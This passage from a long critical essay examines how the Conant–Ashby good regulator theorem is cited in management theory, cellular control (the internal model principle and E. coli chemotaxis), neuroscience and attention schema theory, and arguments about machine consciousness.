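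The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *Kybernetes*. In the issue's introduction, *A manifesto for model-based management*, Schwaninger and Perez Ríos (2010) respond to managers who think the world now changes too fast for models to help. They argue that faster change makes good models more necessary and add "we can prove it", citing the theorem as proof. They may well be right, but the theorem has no term for the speed of change, so it can't prove their claim.

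Grösser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2014) make a bolder claim in their foreword to *Modellbasiertes Management*, a volume of German conference papers. They quote the 1970 title as the basis of model-based management. They take it to mean that a management process can be no more effective than the model it builds on, because the model determines which facts managers consciously notice. They call this a universally valid law because, they argue, people always decide on the basis of models, whether they know it or not.

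The claim that management is no better than its model differs from the paper's title, and even more from what the paper proves. It requires a way of ranking models, but the theorem ranks only regulators, by the entropy they leave. Suppose the manager of the wagon yard believes the moon governs the deliveries, but follows the three-part rule on a card his predecessor left behind. He keeps the yard as steady as anyone could with three responses, so if his model is his belief about the moon, his management is far better than his model.

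Grösser and colleagues might reply that his real model is the card, but their definition of a mental model, an observer's conceptual representation of external matters, fits the moon better. If "model" includes whatever steers a decision, the law means only that decisions are as good as whatever produces them.

The argument for universal validity is also weakened by its own premise. If everyone decides on the basis of models, then bad managers have them too, so having a model can't be what distinguishes a good regulator. The difference would have to lie in the model's quality, which the theorem gives no way to measure.

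The point about what managers notice is partly right. The manager who depends on the second clerk can't get below 1.92 bits, however clever he is, because he can't respond differently to deliveries that look the same to him. This limit on management is real, but it comes from a lack of information, which the 1970 proof rules out by assumption.

Organisations also differ from the proof's setup in other ways. Managers work from reports, seldom see the full state, and don't have the table that maps states and actions to outcomes. Beer treats that table as a black box that can't be inspected, an approach he learned in military research, where the enemy doesn't reveal his rules. Managers also discover many problems from their results, which is the error control that Conant and Ashby set aside. The loops would work in real time in an ideal organisation, but Beer told the Falcondale group that in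 practice they have "awful lags".

Minimising outcome entropy is also the wrong goal for a firm, because a company that has gone bankrupt and closed is highly predictable. Beer's aim is homeostasis, which he defines in his glossary as holding critical variables within limits despite unexpected disturbance. This is close to Sommerhoff's older idea of success, and a firm can achieve it in many ways without being at an optimum. None of these writers shows that any organisation is at the exact optimum the theorem requires, and Beer thought that many large ones, including hospitals and universities, were only marginally viable.

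In the opening chapter of the German volume, Schwaninger and Grösser complain that people often transfer cybernetic concepts and models improperly between technology, biology and society. Yet ten pages earlier, in a foreword they both signed, they apply a theorem about tables of probabilities directly to company management.

### The theorem as a guide to diagnosis

A defender of the citation can concede all of this and say that the theorem is useful to management as a prompt. A consultant who asks what picture of the firm its directors act on, and what that picture leaves out, is likely to learn something useful. Beer took a similar view of his own model. He wrote that it has no "correct" interpretation, only more or less useful ones, though he thought that some could be incorrect. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it has to give up the words "prove" and "law" and judge the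 prompt by its results.

Beer said that someone who knows the viable system model can expect to find half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so, including some that managers have deliberately hidden. He told the Falcondale group how he would lie on the floor of a hotel bedroom until the early hours, mapping a client's organisation on to the model. The next day he would say that he couldn't understand how some part of the organisation worked, and everybody would go white and wonder who had leaked information.

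Beer's stories come from his own consulting work, and they are more about the speed of diagnosis than about whether the remedies worked. The applications he lists range from a bakery to national governments. The largest was in Chile, from 1971 until the overthrow of Allende's government in 1973. He does not claim success for massive change, and he says that nobody has kept a systematic archive.

Others have had trouble finding evidence of what the model achieves. Walker (2020) reports in *The VSM Guide*, a handbook for practitioners, that Beer had demonstrated efficiency gains of 30 to 60%. Walker had hoped to ask a small business what the model had done for it, but couldn't, because most of the applications were in extremely large companies and most of those were outside the UK. Schwaninger and Perez Ríos mention more than a hundred consulting and training projects that Martin Pfiffner and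 his colleagues at a St Gallen consultancy had carried out with the model in seven years, and regret that nobody had studied them scientifically. They do have a detailed case from the Swiss Youth Hostel Association, in which three authors reconstruct a diagnosis and the structural changes it implied. The case shows how a consultant gets from a diagnosis to a new structure, but a single case can't show how the association would have fared with a different adviser.

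*Governance for intelligent organizations* (Schwaninger, 2019) makes the strongest claim, that case studies and a large-sample study have both corroborated the viable system model. If so, this supports Beer's five functions, but it does not test the theorem. An organisation might do well because it has a working System Four, without being a model of its market in Conant and Ashby's sense. The wagon manager is such a model but has no System Four.

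Testing model-based management would require comparing decisions made with better and worse models of the same problem. One paper in the 2010 special issue comes close. Eric Wolstenholme, David Monk and David Todd compared a conventional cost-benefit analysis of a proposed reform of UK mental health treatment with a simulation of how the system would behave over time. The simulation led to surprising conclusions about how to make treatment more effective, and Schwaninger and Perez Ríos report that the study supported a large investment that was already being implemented. This is a good argument for simulating a health service before spending money on it, but it was too early to know whether patients would be better off.

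## Systems biology: feedback in cells and the internal model principle

Biologists who argue that a cell must contain a model of its surroundings usually rely on the internal model principle, which control theorists proved in the 1970s. Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem also links good regulation to models, and writers in several fields treat the two as versions of one idea. Virgo and colleagues write that control theory took up Conant and Ashby's idea under the name "internal model principle". In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) describe the principle as formalising Conant and Ashby's claim "in some sense". That may be fair as history, but the two results start from different mathematical assumptions and reach different conclusions. Nearly all the evidence from cells bears only on the internal model principle.

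### The principle and its conditions

A control engineer distinguishes between the plant (the thing being controlled), the controller, and an outside source of disturbances. The engineer knows what class of disturbance the source can produce, such as constant pushes of unknown size or oscillations of one known frequency, but not which one will occur. The controller must bring the error (the gap between the plant's output and its target) to zero in the long run for every disturbance in the class, even when the plant's parameters differ from the values the engineer assumed.

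Francis and Wonham proved that a controller for a linear system can succeed only if it uses feedback from the regulated variable and has in its feedback path "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) quote these words in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* and explain that the model must be able to generate every disturbance in the class by itself when the error is zero. A controller facing constant disturbances needs an integrator, which adds up the error over time and holds its total once the error vanishes. If the disturbances are oscillations of frequency ω, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

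The conclusion fails without some condition such as robustness. Bin and colleagues give the trivial case of a system whose output stays at its target whatever happens. Such a system regulates perfectly without containing a model.

The conclusion is also narrower than the word "model" suggests. The controller has to copy the dynamics of the disturbances, but the principle does not require it to copy the plant. In the standard setting, the source of the disturbances takes no input from the plant or the controller, so a copy of that source contains no information about the effects of the controller's actions.

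### An integrator at work

Let u be the disturbance, x the controller's compensating action and y the output, with

y = u − x,  dx/dt = 0.5(y − y₀).

The controller raises x while y is above its target y₀ and lowers it while y is below, so x is a running total of past error. Suppose y₀ = 3 and u = 10, and the system is at rest with x = 7. If u jumps to 12, the output y jumps to 5, an error of 2. The error then shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, to 0.74 after two units of time and 0.01 after ten, while x climbs towards 9. After a jump of any other size, y also returns to 3.

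If u instead rises steadily at 0.1 per unit of time, x must rise at the same rate to keep pace, which requires 0.5(y − y₀) = 0.1. An error of 0.2 therefore remains for as long as u keeps rising. If u varies as sin(0.5t), the output keeps oscillating too, with 71% of the disturbance's amplitude.

The integrator "models" only constant disturbances. When the error is zero, dx/dt = 0, so x stays constant. This equation has the same form as du/dt = 0, which generates constant disturbances, and the integrator models them only in this sense. To cope with disturbances that rise steadily, the controller would need a second integrator to store the slope.

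Substituting the first equation into the second gives dx/dt = 0.5(u − y₀ − x), which describes a slow thermometer that reads u with a fixed offset. So the same device can be described as a controller with an internal model of its environment or as a slow thermometer.

In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) call integral control the clearest success of regulation theory. Most industrial controllers use it, and it needs no calibration because a single integrator can produce any constant signal. For more complicated disturbances, the controller needs an exact copy of whatever generates them, including its parameters. Sepulchre and colleagues think this is unrealistic in a variable environment, where there may be no true parameter values to match.

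### Why the principle is not a special case of the theorem

The example above shows that the internal model principle is not just the good regulator theorem restricted to ordinary differential equations. Suppose a regulator measures u directly and immediately sets x = u − 3. The output stays at 3 whether u is constant, rising or oscillating, so the outcome entropy is 0 bits. The action is also a function of the state. By the 1970 definition, this regulator is therefore optimal and a model of the system, but it has no integrator or other dynamics. If the principle were just the theorem applied to differential equations, the regulator would have to contain a copy of the disturbance's generator, which it does not.

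It falls outside the principle because it has no feedback and is not robust. Suppose the disturbance has 10% more effect than the designer thought, so that y = 1.1u − x. When u is 12, the output stays at 4.2. The integral controller brings it back to 3 by raising x to 10.2.

The integral controller, too, fails Conant and Ashby's condition. While it is settling, x depends on past errors as well as on u, so the controller can respond to the same disturbance with different actions at different times. It is also error-controlled, whereas the theorem is about cause control.

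The two results also use different definitions of a model. For a system without inputs, Baltieri and colleagues write the definition behind the principle as a mapping μ from the environment's states onto the controller's states, such that

μ[E(s)] = C[μ(s)],

where E gives the environment's next state and C the controller's next state once regulation has settled. This mapping preserves transitions, as Hartmanis and Stearns's does and the 1970 theorem's need not.

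Even this definition is weak on its own. A device with only one state satisfies the equation for any environment, because every state of the environment maps to that one state, which never changes. The other assumptions therefore matter a great deal, and Baltieri and colleagues find one of them, used in the standard proof, hard to motivate.

### Chemotaxis in *E. coli*

The main biological case is chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria towards nutrients and other attractants. *Escherichia coli* alternates straight runs with tumbles that point it in a new direction, and it tumbles less while conditions are improving. After a sudden rise in attractant, its tumbling drops, then recovers even though the attractant is still there. Biologists call this recovery adaptation, or perfect adaptation if tumbling returns exactly to its earlier level.

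The recovery is close to exact. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) presents recordings from living *E. coli* made with fluorescence resonance energy transfer, a technique that detects how close two labelled proteins are. After each step in the stimulus, the signal changes quickly, then returns towards its old level even though the stimulus persists.

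Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested how far this depends on the amount of each protein in the cell by altering the concentrations of proteins in the chemotaxis network and observing how the bacteria responded to attractants. The time needed to adapt and the steady-state behaviour varied strongly, but the precision of adaptation did not. *E. coli* can also still perform chemotaxis with up to 6.6 times the usual amount of all the chemotaxis proteins at once.

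Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, proposed an explanation. They took an existing model of the network by Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler and showed that integral feedback is built into its structure. In the model, receptors on the cell surface carry small chemical tags called methyl groups, which alter their activity. One enzyme, CheR, adds tags to all receptors at a steady rate. Another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors. Write m for the level of methylation and A for the fraction of receptors that are active. In its simplest form the mechanism is

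dm/dt = r − bA = −b(A − r/b).

Methylation is therefore a running total of the error in activity, and it stops changing only when A = r/b, which does not depend on the amount of attractant. With r = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a third of the receptors are active at rest. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, r doubles and the resting fraction rises to two thirds, but the cell still returns exactly to that fraction after any step in attractant. Alon and colleagues observed this pattern, in which the resting state shifted but adaptation stayed precise.

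Whether adaptation is exact depends on the model's assumptions. In *Perfect and Near-Perfect Adaptation in a Model of Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Mello and Tu (2003) modelled the pathway from attractant binding to the motor signal and derived a full set of conditions it must satisfy for perfect adaptation.

Yi and colleagues went further and argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must use integral control in some form. This is a much better argument than most of those built on Conant and Ashby's title. Yi and colleagues started from a property that experimenters can measure, exact recovery despite large changes in protein levels, and inferred a structure that experimenters can look for. Their argument depends on the internal model principle. The good regulator theorem would not support it, because a regulator can satisfy that theorem without an integrator.

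### Sontag's version for living systems

Francis and Wonham's proof is hard to apply to a bacterium. It assumes a separate plant and controller, but a cell regulates itself, and Bin and colleagues doubt that it is natural to require a separate controller to be robust in that case. They add that few biological systems are even approximately linear. For nonlinear systems in general, Bin and others have proved that no controller with finitely many state variables can guarantee zero error under arbitrary changes to the plant.

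*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) gives a version of the internal model principle better suited to cells. Sontag points out that robustness in Francis and Wonham's sense would require *E. coli* to adapt perfectly even if arbitrary direct connections ran from the chemicals outside to the motor signals, which seems difficult to check by experiment. He replaces this condition with signal detection, which requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input. An engineer designing a car's suspension would prefer that passengers not notice a bump at all, but a cell often needs to detect a change and then return to normal.

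Sontag proves that, under two further technical conditions, a system that detects changes and adapts to a class of inputs must contain a subsystem that can generate every input in that class. This subsystem takes only the system's output as its input. The inputs must keep returning close to where they started, which includes constants and oscillations but excludes steady rises.

Sontag applies the theorem to a model of *E. coli* whose two variables are the concentrations of bound and unbound receptors. Their sum changes at a rate equal to the output error, so the sum is the integrator. Sontag notes that the theorem was not needed here, because anyone who has the equations can find the integrator directly. It is more useful to someone who has measured exact adaptation and does not yet know the mechanism, because it rules out every candidate that satisfies the theorem's other conditions but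 lacks an integrator.

### What it means for a cell to "contain" the model

The word "contain" in Sontag's theorem allows for a change of coordinates, and this weakens it considerably. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) puts the principle in just this form: one should be able to recast any system that adapts to steps as one that integrates its error. Bin and colleagues work through a common arrangement in cells, the incoherent feedforward loop, in which an input promotes a product directly and also inhibits it through an intermediate:

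dx/dt = αu − δx,  dy/dt = βu/x − γy.

Nothing here looks like feedback from y. The intermediate x simply follows the input, and y responds to the ratio of the two. For a constant input, x settles at αu/δ and y at βδ/(αγ), so the final output does not depend on u. But if one defines a new variable z = αy − β log x, the terms in u cancel and

dz/dt = αγ(y₀ − y).

So z integrates the error, as the theorem requires. If all four constants are 1 and the input jumps from 1 to 2, y ends at 1 and z falls from 1 to about 0.31. One could calculate the new input from this final value of z.

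The variable z is a mathematical combination of two concentrations, one of them on a logarithmic scale, and not the concentration of any molecule in the cell. A biologist who looked for the internal model by deleting one component at a time would find x, which behaves like an ordinary sensor, and y, the output. The theorem's conclusion is true of this circuit, but it does not predict a component that represents the environment.

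The same holds when engineers build the integrator deliberately. In the antithetic controller, which biologists have built in *E. coli*, the cell makes one molecule at a rate set by the target and another at a rate set by the output, and the two bind and inactivate each other. Each binding removes one of each, so the difference between their amounts changes only at the rate y₀ − y. That difference is the integrator, and neither molecule holds it alone. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) similarly notes that adaptation to steps in chemotaxis requires integral feedback, but that several mathematical structures could provide it and several kinds of biochemistry could implement each structure.

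### Near-perfect adaptation and changing inputs

The principle concerns errors that go exactly to zero, as in perfect adaptation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* says that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare, and that near-perfect adaptation might be good enough for a living cell.

If the controller in the worked example leaks 1% of its total per unit of time, then dx/dt = 0.5(y − y₀) − 0.01x. Such a leak is plausible because cells dilute their contents as they grow. When u jumps from 10 to 12, the output now recovers from 98% of the jump, which most experimenters would happily call adaptation. But when the error is zero, the leaky controller's total drains away, so it can no longer generate a constant, and strictly it contains no model of constant disturbances. Like the regulator that chose its best action ninety-nine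 times in a hundred, it works very well but falls outside the ideal case that the mathematics covers. An engineer would reasonably say that it has an approximate integrator, but showing that near-perfect adaptation needs even an approximate integrator requires a separate argument.

In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) note that integral feedback guarantees a return to the resting state only when the input stays constant. A bacterium changes its own input by swimming, which can keep its sensors away from that state.

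The bacterium probably depends on the lasting error that an integrator leaves when its input keeps rising. This error keeps the bacterium going as it climbs a gradient, whereas at its resting activity it moves at random. A second running total would cancel the error from a steady rise, so the bacterium would gradually go back to moving at random even during a steady climb. A fuller internal model, in the sense of the principle, would therefore make its activity steadier but could make it worse at finding food. This makes chemotaxis an odd case to cite for the general view that better regulators have better models.

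### Microbes that prepare for what comes next

An integrator reacts to a change after it happens, but some organisms appear to prepare in advance, which sounds closer to having a model in the everyday sense. Sontag suggests that circadian clocks might count as internal models of day and night, since a system that adapts to a periodic input needs an oscillator. To apply his theorem, though, a biologist would first have to find a quantity in the cell that returns to a fixed level despite the daily cycle, and the existence of a clock does not show that there is one. The clock's accuracy also matters, because a clock with a 25-hour period would be half a day out after twelve days unless daylight reset it.

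Two experimental studies looked at whether cells use one event to anticipate another. When *E. coli* enters a mammal's gut, it meets warmth and then a shortage of oxygen. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) compared how its gene activity changes after a rise in temperature and after a fall in oxygen, and found the two responses strongly correlated. When they let the bacteria evolve in conditions that broke the natural association between warmth and low oxygen, the two responses became decoupled.

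Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Prediction of Environmental Changes by Microorganisms*, studied how *E. coli* and yeast respond to pairs of stimuli that occur in a regular order in nature. Exposure to the earlier stimulus made the organisms fitter when the later one arrived. The earlier stimulus switched on genes for coping with the later one, but not vice versa. *E. coli* strains exposed to only the earlier stimulus for many generations in the laboratory lost the anticipatory response.

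The evolution experiments test the claim that these responses exist because of the order of events in the organism's habitat. If the responses were only a side effect of shared chemistry, they would have been less likely to disappear when that order did. The results are consistent with the further claim that the microbes have a model of their environment, but they do not test it. A single regulatory link from warmth to the genes for low oxygen would produce the same data, much as the caretaker's card produces the right boiler setting. To distinguish a model from a single link, researchers could double the usual delay between warmth and the loss of oxygen and see whether individual cells learn to postpone their preparations without further evolution.

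Neither theorem predicts the result of that experiment. The microbes are not holding an output exactly at a target against a known class of disturbances, and nobody has shown that they minimise the entropy of any outcome.

### Which theorem the biological citations need

Some recent papers on living systems do cite Conant and Ashby. Baltieri and colleagues open with the 1970 slogan, but their argument is about the internal model principle, and they also trace biologists' work on homeostasis and perfect adaptation, including in bacteria, to that principle. They cite the 1970 theorem as part of the idea's history, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

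Ruffini asks how to tell whether a cell, an organism or an engineered device keeps itself going by running a model of its world. He cites the 1970 theorem as the classical statement and the internal model principle as the rigorous one. Neither answers his question, because a regulator can satisfy the 1970 theorem with nothing inside it, and the internal model principle applies only under conditions that a given cell may not meet. He therefore proves his own result about the information that a regulator and its world share.

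Virgo and colleagues also discuss organisms, observing that a living thing mostly regulates its own internal state, such as its body temperature, whereas the controller in the classical setting regulates something outside itself. They cite Conant and Ashby as the source of their question and use a new theorem to answer it.

They also trace the influence of the 1970 paper to a definition of "semantic information" that Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed in 2018. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count a system's information about its environment as semantic if the system needs it to continue existing. To measure it, one scrambles only the correlation between the system and its environment, then sees how much this reduces the system's ability to survive. For *E. coli*, that would mean breaking the link between a cell's methylation level and the attractant around it, then counting how many more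 cells starve. Such an experiment could show that the bacterium depends on its stored information, whether or not it meets any definition of a good regulator.

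## Neuroscience: why the brain is said to need a model

Conant and Ashby applied their theorem to the brain themselves. They write in their abstract that a brain must learn "by the formation of a model (or models) of its environment" if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival. They knew only of suggestions by others that the brain might work this way, and they thought a proof would show neurophysiologists what to look for.

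### A "theoretical neurology"

Conant and Ashby compare the brain with the heart. Two centuries ago, they write, people assumed that whatever the heart did was right. Engineers now know enough about pumping to work out what a heart should do and measure how efficiently it does it. Conant and Ashby expected the theory of regulation to provide a similar standard for the brain, and they credit their theorem with founding a "theoretical neurology". They end the paper by declaring that the brain "must" model its environment and that nobody can question this any longer.

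The comparison works better for regulation than for modelling. A physiologist can record a cow's blood temperature, calculate the entropy and ask how much lower it could be. But Conant and Ashby wanted to measure how efficiently the brain models what it regulates, and the theorem has no scale for that because, by its definition, a regulator either is a model or is not.

Even a yes-or-no conclusion about the brain needs premises that the theorem does not supply. One is that the brain minimises the entropy of some outcome. That is a different goal from survival, since a dead cow in a cold store has a steadier temperature than a live one in a field. Another is that the brain has reached the exact minimum and responds without any randomness. (The word "efficient" in the abstract corresponds to "simplest" in the theorem and does not refer to saving energy or nerve cells.) Nerve cells release their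 chemical signals partly at random, so the same situation can lead to slightly different movements. If the differences are harmless, the brain regulates just as well, but it is not a model by the 1970 definition.

For the theorem to apply, the brain would also need a full view of the system's state, but it has only its senses. The environment would also have to be part of what the brain regulates. Conant and Ashby write that any regulator must model what it regulates, then conclude that the brain models its environment. But a cow regulates its blood, not the wind. One can count the wind as part of the system along with the blood, as they count the pheasant's flight as part of the hunter's system, but then the model is a model of the environment only because someone defined the system that way. The claim about learning needs a further premise, because the proof compares finished regulators.

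If all these premises hold, the theorem implies that an experimenter should find a consistent response to each state of the system. The knee-jerk reflex is one such response, and it runs through the spinal cord without requiring the brain.

### Regulating the body

A more physiological argument starts from the brain's dependence on the body, which supplies its energy and maintains the chemical environment it needs. Stephan and colleagues argue in *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (2016) that the brain could not have evolved independently of the body, so controlling the body must be one of the brain's primary purposes. Many researchers infer that the brain must therefore model the body. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion and Anil Seth's "cybernetic Bayesian brain" are well-known accounts of the mind that start from this kind of regulation.

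The brain controls part of the body through reflexes, which correct the gap between a set point and the sensed level. Physiologists have mapped such circuits for blood acidity, body temperature and glucose, among others. Stephan and colleagues think these reflexes are probably only the lowest layer of control. Allostasis, which adjusts the body before a need arises, is above them. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* gives blood oxygen as an example of a quantity that must stay within tight limits, and blood pressure as one that has to vary with circumstances. A fixed set point suits blood oxygen much better than blood pressure.

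The physiologist Peter Sterling argued for allostasis on grounds of efficiency. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* lists the principles he set out in 2004: efficient organisms must trade one need against another, which requires the brain to predict what the body will need. Sensors and organs then adapt to the range of demand the brain expects. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* adds that reflexes are not enough in a complex environment, because an animal must also act. Reflexes cannot maintain an animal's glucose indefinitely if the animal never looks for food.

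Researchers then argue that the brain needs a model in order to predict. To forecast the body's needs, it must work out the body's present state from incomplete signals. *Interpreting Anxiety Disorders From the Perspective of Interoceptive Computational Models* describes a scheme with three models: one to represent the state of the body, one to guide the response and one to predict what comes next. This argument takes set points and feedback from general control theory and does not need the 1970 theorem. The theorem could not replace the argument, because the theorem's proof involves neither forecasts nor hidden states.

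Allostasis resembles the cause control of Conant and Ashby's cow, which produces more heat before its blood has cooled. But a nerve running from the skin to a heat-producing centre could trigger this response without a forecast. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* describes allostasis as preparing for several possible events, which is more than the cow's skin reflex does. Even so, an animal could in principle prepare by following a long enough list of rules.

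The length of that list strengthens the case for a model. Suppose ten yes-or-no cues, such as a smell or a rustle in the grass, affect how likely an animal is to have to run. There are 1,024 possible combinations. A table that gave the right heart rate for each one would regulate the heart as well as any model and would fully satisfy Conant and Ashby's theorem, but the animal would have to inherit or learn every entry separately. An animal that had learned how the cues relate to one another could respond sensibly to a combination it had never met. This is an argument from efficiency in the ordinary sense, and it makes a model likely but not necessary.

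The details of such a model are still unsettled. *Arts engagement, active inference, and allostatic regulation* (2026) finds a deep correspondence between allostasis and active inference, an account of the brain in terms of prediction. But it cautions that claiming the two are formally identical would first require specifying the model and its prediction errors.

### Controlling attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues at Princeton make a similar argument about attention. The brain cannot process everything in depth, so signals compete, and the winners have more influence on memory and action. A loud noise can capture attention, but people can also direct it themselves. According to attention schema theory, the brain directs attention with the help of a simplified model of it, the attention schema. Graziano compares this to the body schema, the brain's model of the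 body's shape and position.

Graziano and his colleagues also use the theory to explain consciousness. The schema leaves out nerve cells and competing signals, so a brain that relied on it would describe its attention as a mysterious inner power to take hold of things. They think this is why people believe they have subjective experience.

The argument for the attention schema has varied in strength. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, write that a simple model is "useful" for controlling a complicated system, and they appeal to control theory in general. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, write that any good controller "requires a model of the thing it controls", which they call a general principle in engineering. *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) claims only that the brain "may need" a model of attention.

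Wilterson and Graziano cite three references for the strongest version of the principle, but none establishes it as they state it. The first is Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, whose theorem requires only a mapping from states to actions. The second is a textbook on model predictive control, in which engineers give the controller an explicit model of the plant to use in planning ahead. This method works well, but its success does not show that other methods fail. The third is Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, which requires a copy of whatever generates the disturbances, not of the thing controlled. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) also cites Conant and Ashby, but only as an inspiration for attention schema theory.

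Wilterson and Graziano treat the value of a schema as an empirical question, however, and they built an artificial agent to answer it.

### An agent that catches a ball

The agent plays a video game on a grid of 10 × 10 pixels. A ball, one black pixel, appears in the top row and falls one row at a time, so a game lasts ten steps. The ball moves diagonally until it is above a randomly chosen end point, then drops straight down. The agent moves a paddle three pixels wide along the bottom row to try to catch the ball.

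The agent sees the ball through heavy noise. At every step, each pixel that does not contain the ball has a 50% chance of turning black. The noise does not affect the paddle's row or the attention spotlight, a square of 3 × 3 pixels. The spotlight starts on the ball, as if the ball's appearance had captured the agent's attention. The agent then has to move the spotlight itself, one pixel at a time in any of eight directions.

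The attention schema is a second grid of the same size, in which a block of nine black pixels marks the spotlight's current position. It contains no information about the ball and does not predict where the spotlight will go next, so the agent has to learn any such predictions.

At each step the agent gains half a point if the ball is in the spotlight and loses half a point otherwise. It gains two points for a catch and loses two for a miss. A perfect game therefore scores 7, with 5 for attention and 2 for the catch.

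The agent is a neural network with three layers of 200 units and a memory of every earlier step in the current game. It learns by deep Q-learning, a standard method in which a network estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring. Wilterson and Graziano trained it on 150,000 games. After every 100 games, they tested it on 200 more from which it did not learn. They repeated the procedure with five networks that started from different random settings, and the results varied very little.

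With the schema working, the agent's attention score rose to about 3.5 out of 5, which means the agent kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 of the ten steps. Its catching score approached 0.8 out of 2, or a catch in about 70% of games. Wilterson and Graziano checked that the agent was using its spotlight by filling it with noise in some tests, and both scores fell sharply. Removing the same amount of noise from random places across the grid did not make up for the loss, and the attention score peaked at about 0.5.

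They next blanked out the schema during tests, after the agent had trained with it. The spotlight still worked and the agent could still move it, but the agent performed much worse on both tasks.

In the central experiment, the schema was blank from the start of training, so the agent never came to depend on it. After 150,000 games, its attention score was only about 0.4, with the ball in the spotlight for about 5.4 steps out of ten. It was also worse at catching the ball than the intact agent.

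### What the schema added

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the visual grid already contains the spotlight's location, since the spotlight shows up as a clean patch in the noise. A lack of this information would therefore not explain the agent's failure. They add that 100 extra inputs could have made learning harder for such a small network, so the result was not certain in advance.

But the clean patch is hard to find. Nine noisy pixels have about a 2% chance of including at most one black pixel, and the grid has 64 positions for a 3 × 3 square. On an average frame, at least one other square will look about as clean as the spotlight. The agent could rule out most of these by comparing successive frames, because the spotlight moves only one pixel at a time, but it would have to learn how. The schema gave the position directly, so the agent didn't have to learn this.

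The schema is more like a gauge than a model in the usual sense, because Wilterson and Graziano programmed it to show the true position of the spotlight, and the agent did not have to build it or keep it accurate. The experiment therefore tests the value of access to the system's state, which Conant and Ashby's proof assumes. Even the intact agent missed about three balls in ten, and nobody has shown that it was an optimal regulator.

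The experiment is good evidence that an explicit schema can help a network of this size learn this task. Wilterson and Graziano do not claim to have shown that every agent needs one. They acknowledge that the network might have learned the task without a schema if it had been trained longer or had more units or layers.

Piefke and colleagues went on to ask whether an agent could develop a schema by itself. They used a similar game, with a different learning method, much larger layers and no memory of earlier frames. Their agent also had a second grid containing a black square, but the square was no longer tied to the spotlight. The agent could move it down, down-left or down-right, as it could the spotlight, and nothing in the rewards told it what the square was for. These are the average scores with noise at 50%:

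| The square on the second grid | Attention (maximum 4) | Catching (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved by the agent | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Tied to the spotlight by the programmers | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Moved at random during tests | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Removed for tests only | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Absent from the start of training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its attention. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the visual grid alone and 81% of the time when it also had the square. The square gave only hints about the spotlight's movements, but they were as useful as the exact copy that the programmers had supplied to another agent.

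How a schema is removed also affects the score. On the attention task, an agent that lost the square after training with it did worse than one that had never had it. Part of the drop in a test like Wilterson and Graziano's second experiment may therefore come from suddenly losing a familiar input. Their third experiment avoids this problem.

Piefke and colleagues then varied the noise and found that the square was most useful at 50%. It helped less at 100%, for instance, because everything outside the spotlight is black and the agent can see at once where its spotlight is. They trained only one agent at each noise level, so the exact peak is uncertain. But if every good controller required a separate model of what it controls, that need would not depend on the noise level.

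Piefke and colleagues also use a weak standard for calling something a schema, because the square only has to carry information about the state of attention. Even a square that moved at random met this standard to some extent, because it started on the spotlight and fell at the same speed. They acknowledge that they made the task easier by giving the agent a ready-made square with only three possible moves.

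Other researchers have looked for a social benefit. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, start from the prediction that an agent can use its own schema to infer what other agents are attending to. *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that agents with a schema were better at judging the attention of others and easier for others to judge. They also did better at painting a scene together in pairs. The improvement was specific to such tasks and did not come from a general increase in network complexity. This social benefit is another reason a brain might have an attention schema, but it is unrelated to what a regulator needs.

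The link with awareness needs separate evidence. Wilterson and Graziano point to experiments in which a stimulus attracts people's attention without their being aware of it. People then cannot deliberately sustain their attention on the stimulus, or suppress that attention when the stimulus is a distraction. These findings suggest that awareness and the control of attention are linked. They fit the theory that awareness is the brain's model of attention, but they would also fit a theory in which awareness helps control attention in some other way.

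### From good regulation to machine consciousness

Bishop and Nasuto (2026) report in a footnote in *From Maps to Metabolism* that people sometimes use the theorem to argue that a machine that regulates well has a mind of some kind, though they do not name anyone who does. The argument combines the theorem's claim that every good regulator contains a model with the assumption that containing a model is enough for some form of cognition or experience.

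They reply that the theorem gives a necessary condition for effective regulation, whereas the argument needs a sufficient condition for consciousness. They write that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense and regulates the temperature effectively, but nobody concludes that the thermostat is conscious. The objection is sound, because even if all good regulators had models, it would not follow that everything with a model has experiences.

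But Bishop and Nasuto concede more than they need to. In their version of the theorem, a good regulator "must contain" a model, and they grant "entirely" that regulation needs internal models. Conant and Ashby did not prove this. The lever stuck at r1 met the theorem's condition and was an optimal regulator, though it had nothing inside it. The thermostat is also an awkward example, because it contains a part that responds to temperature, which most people would call a sensor rather than a model.

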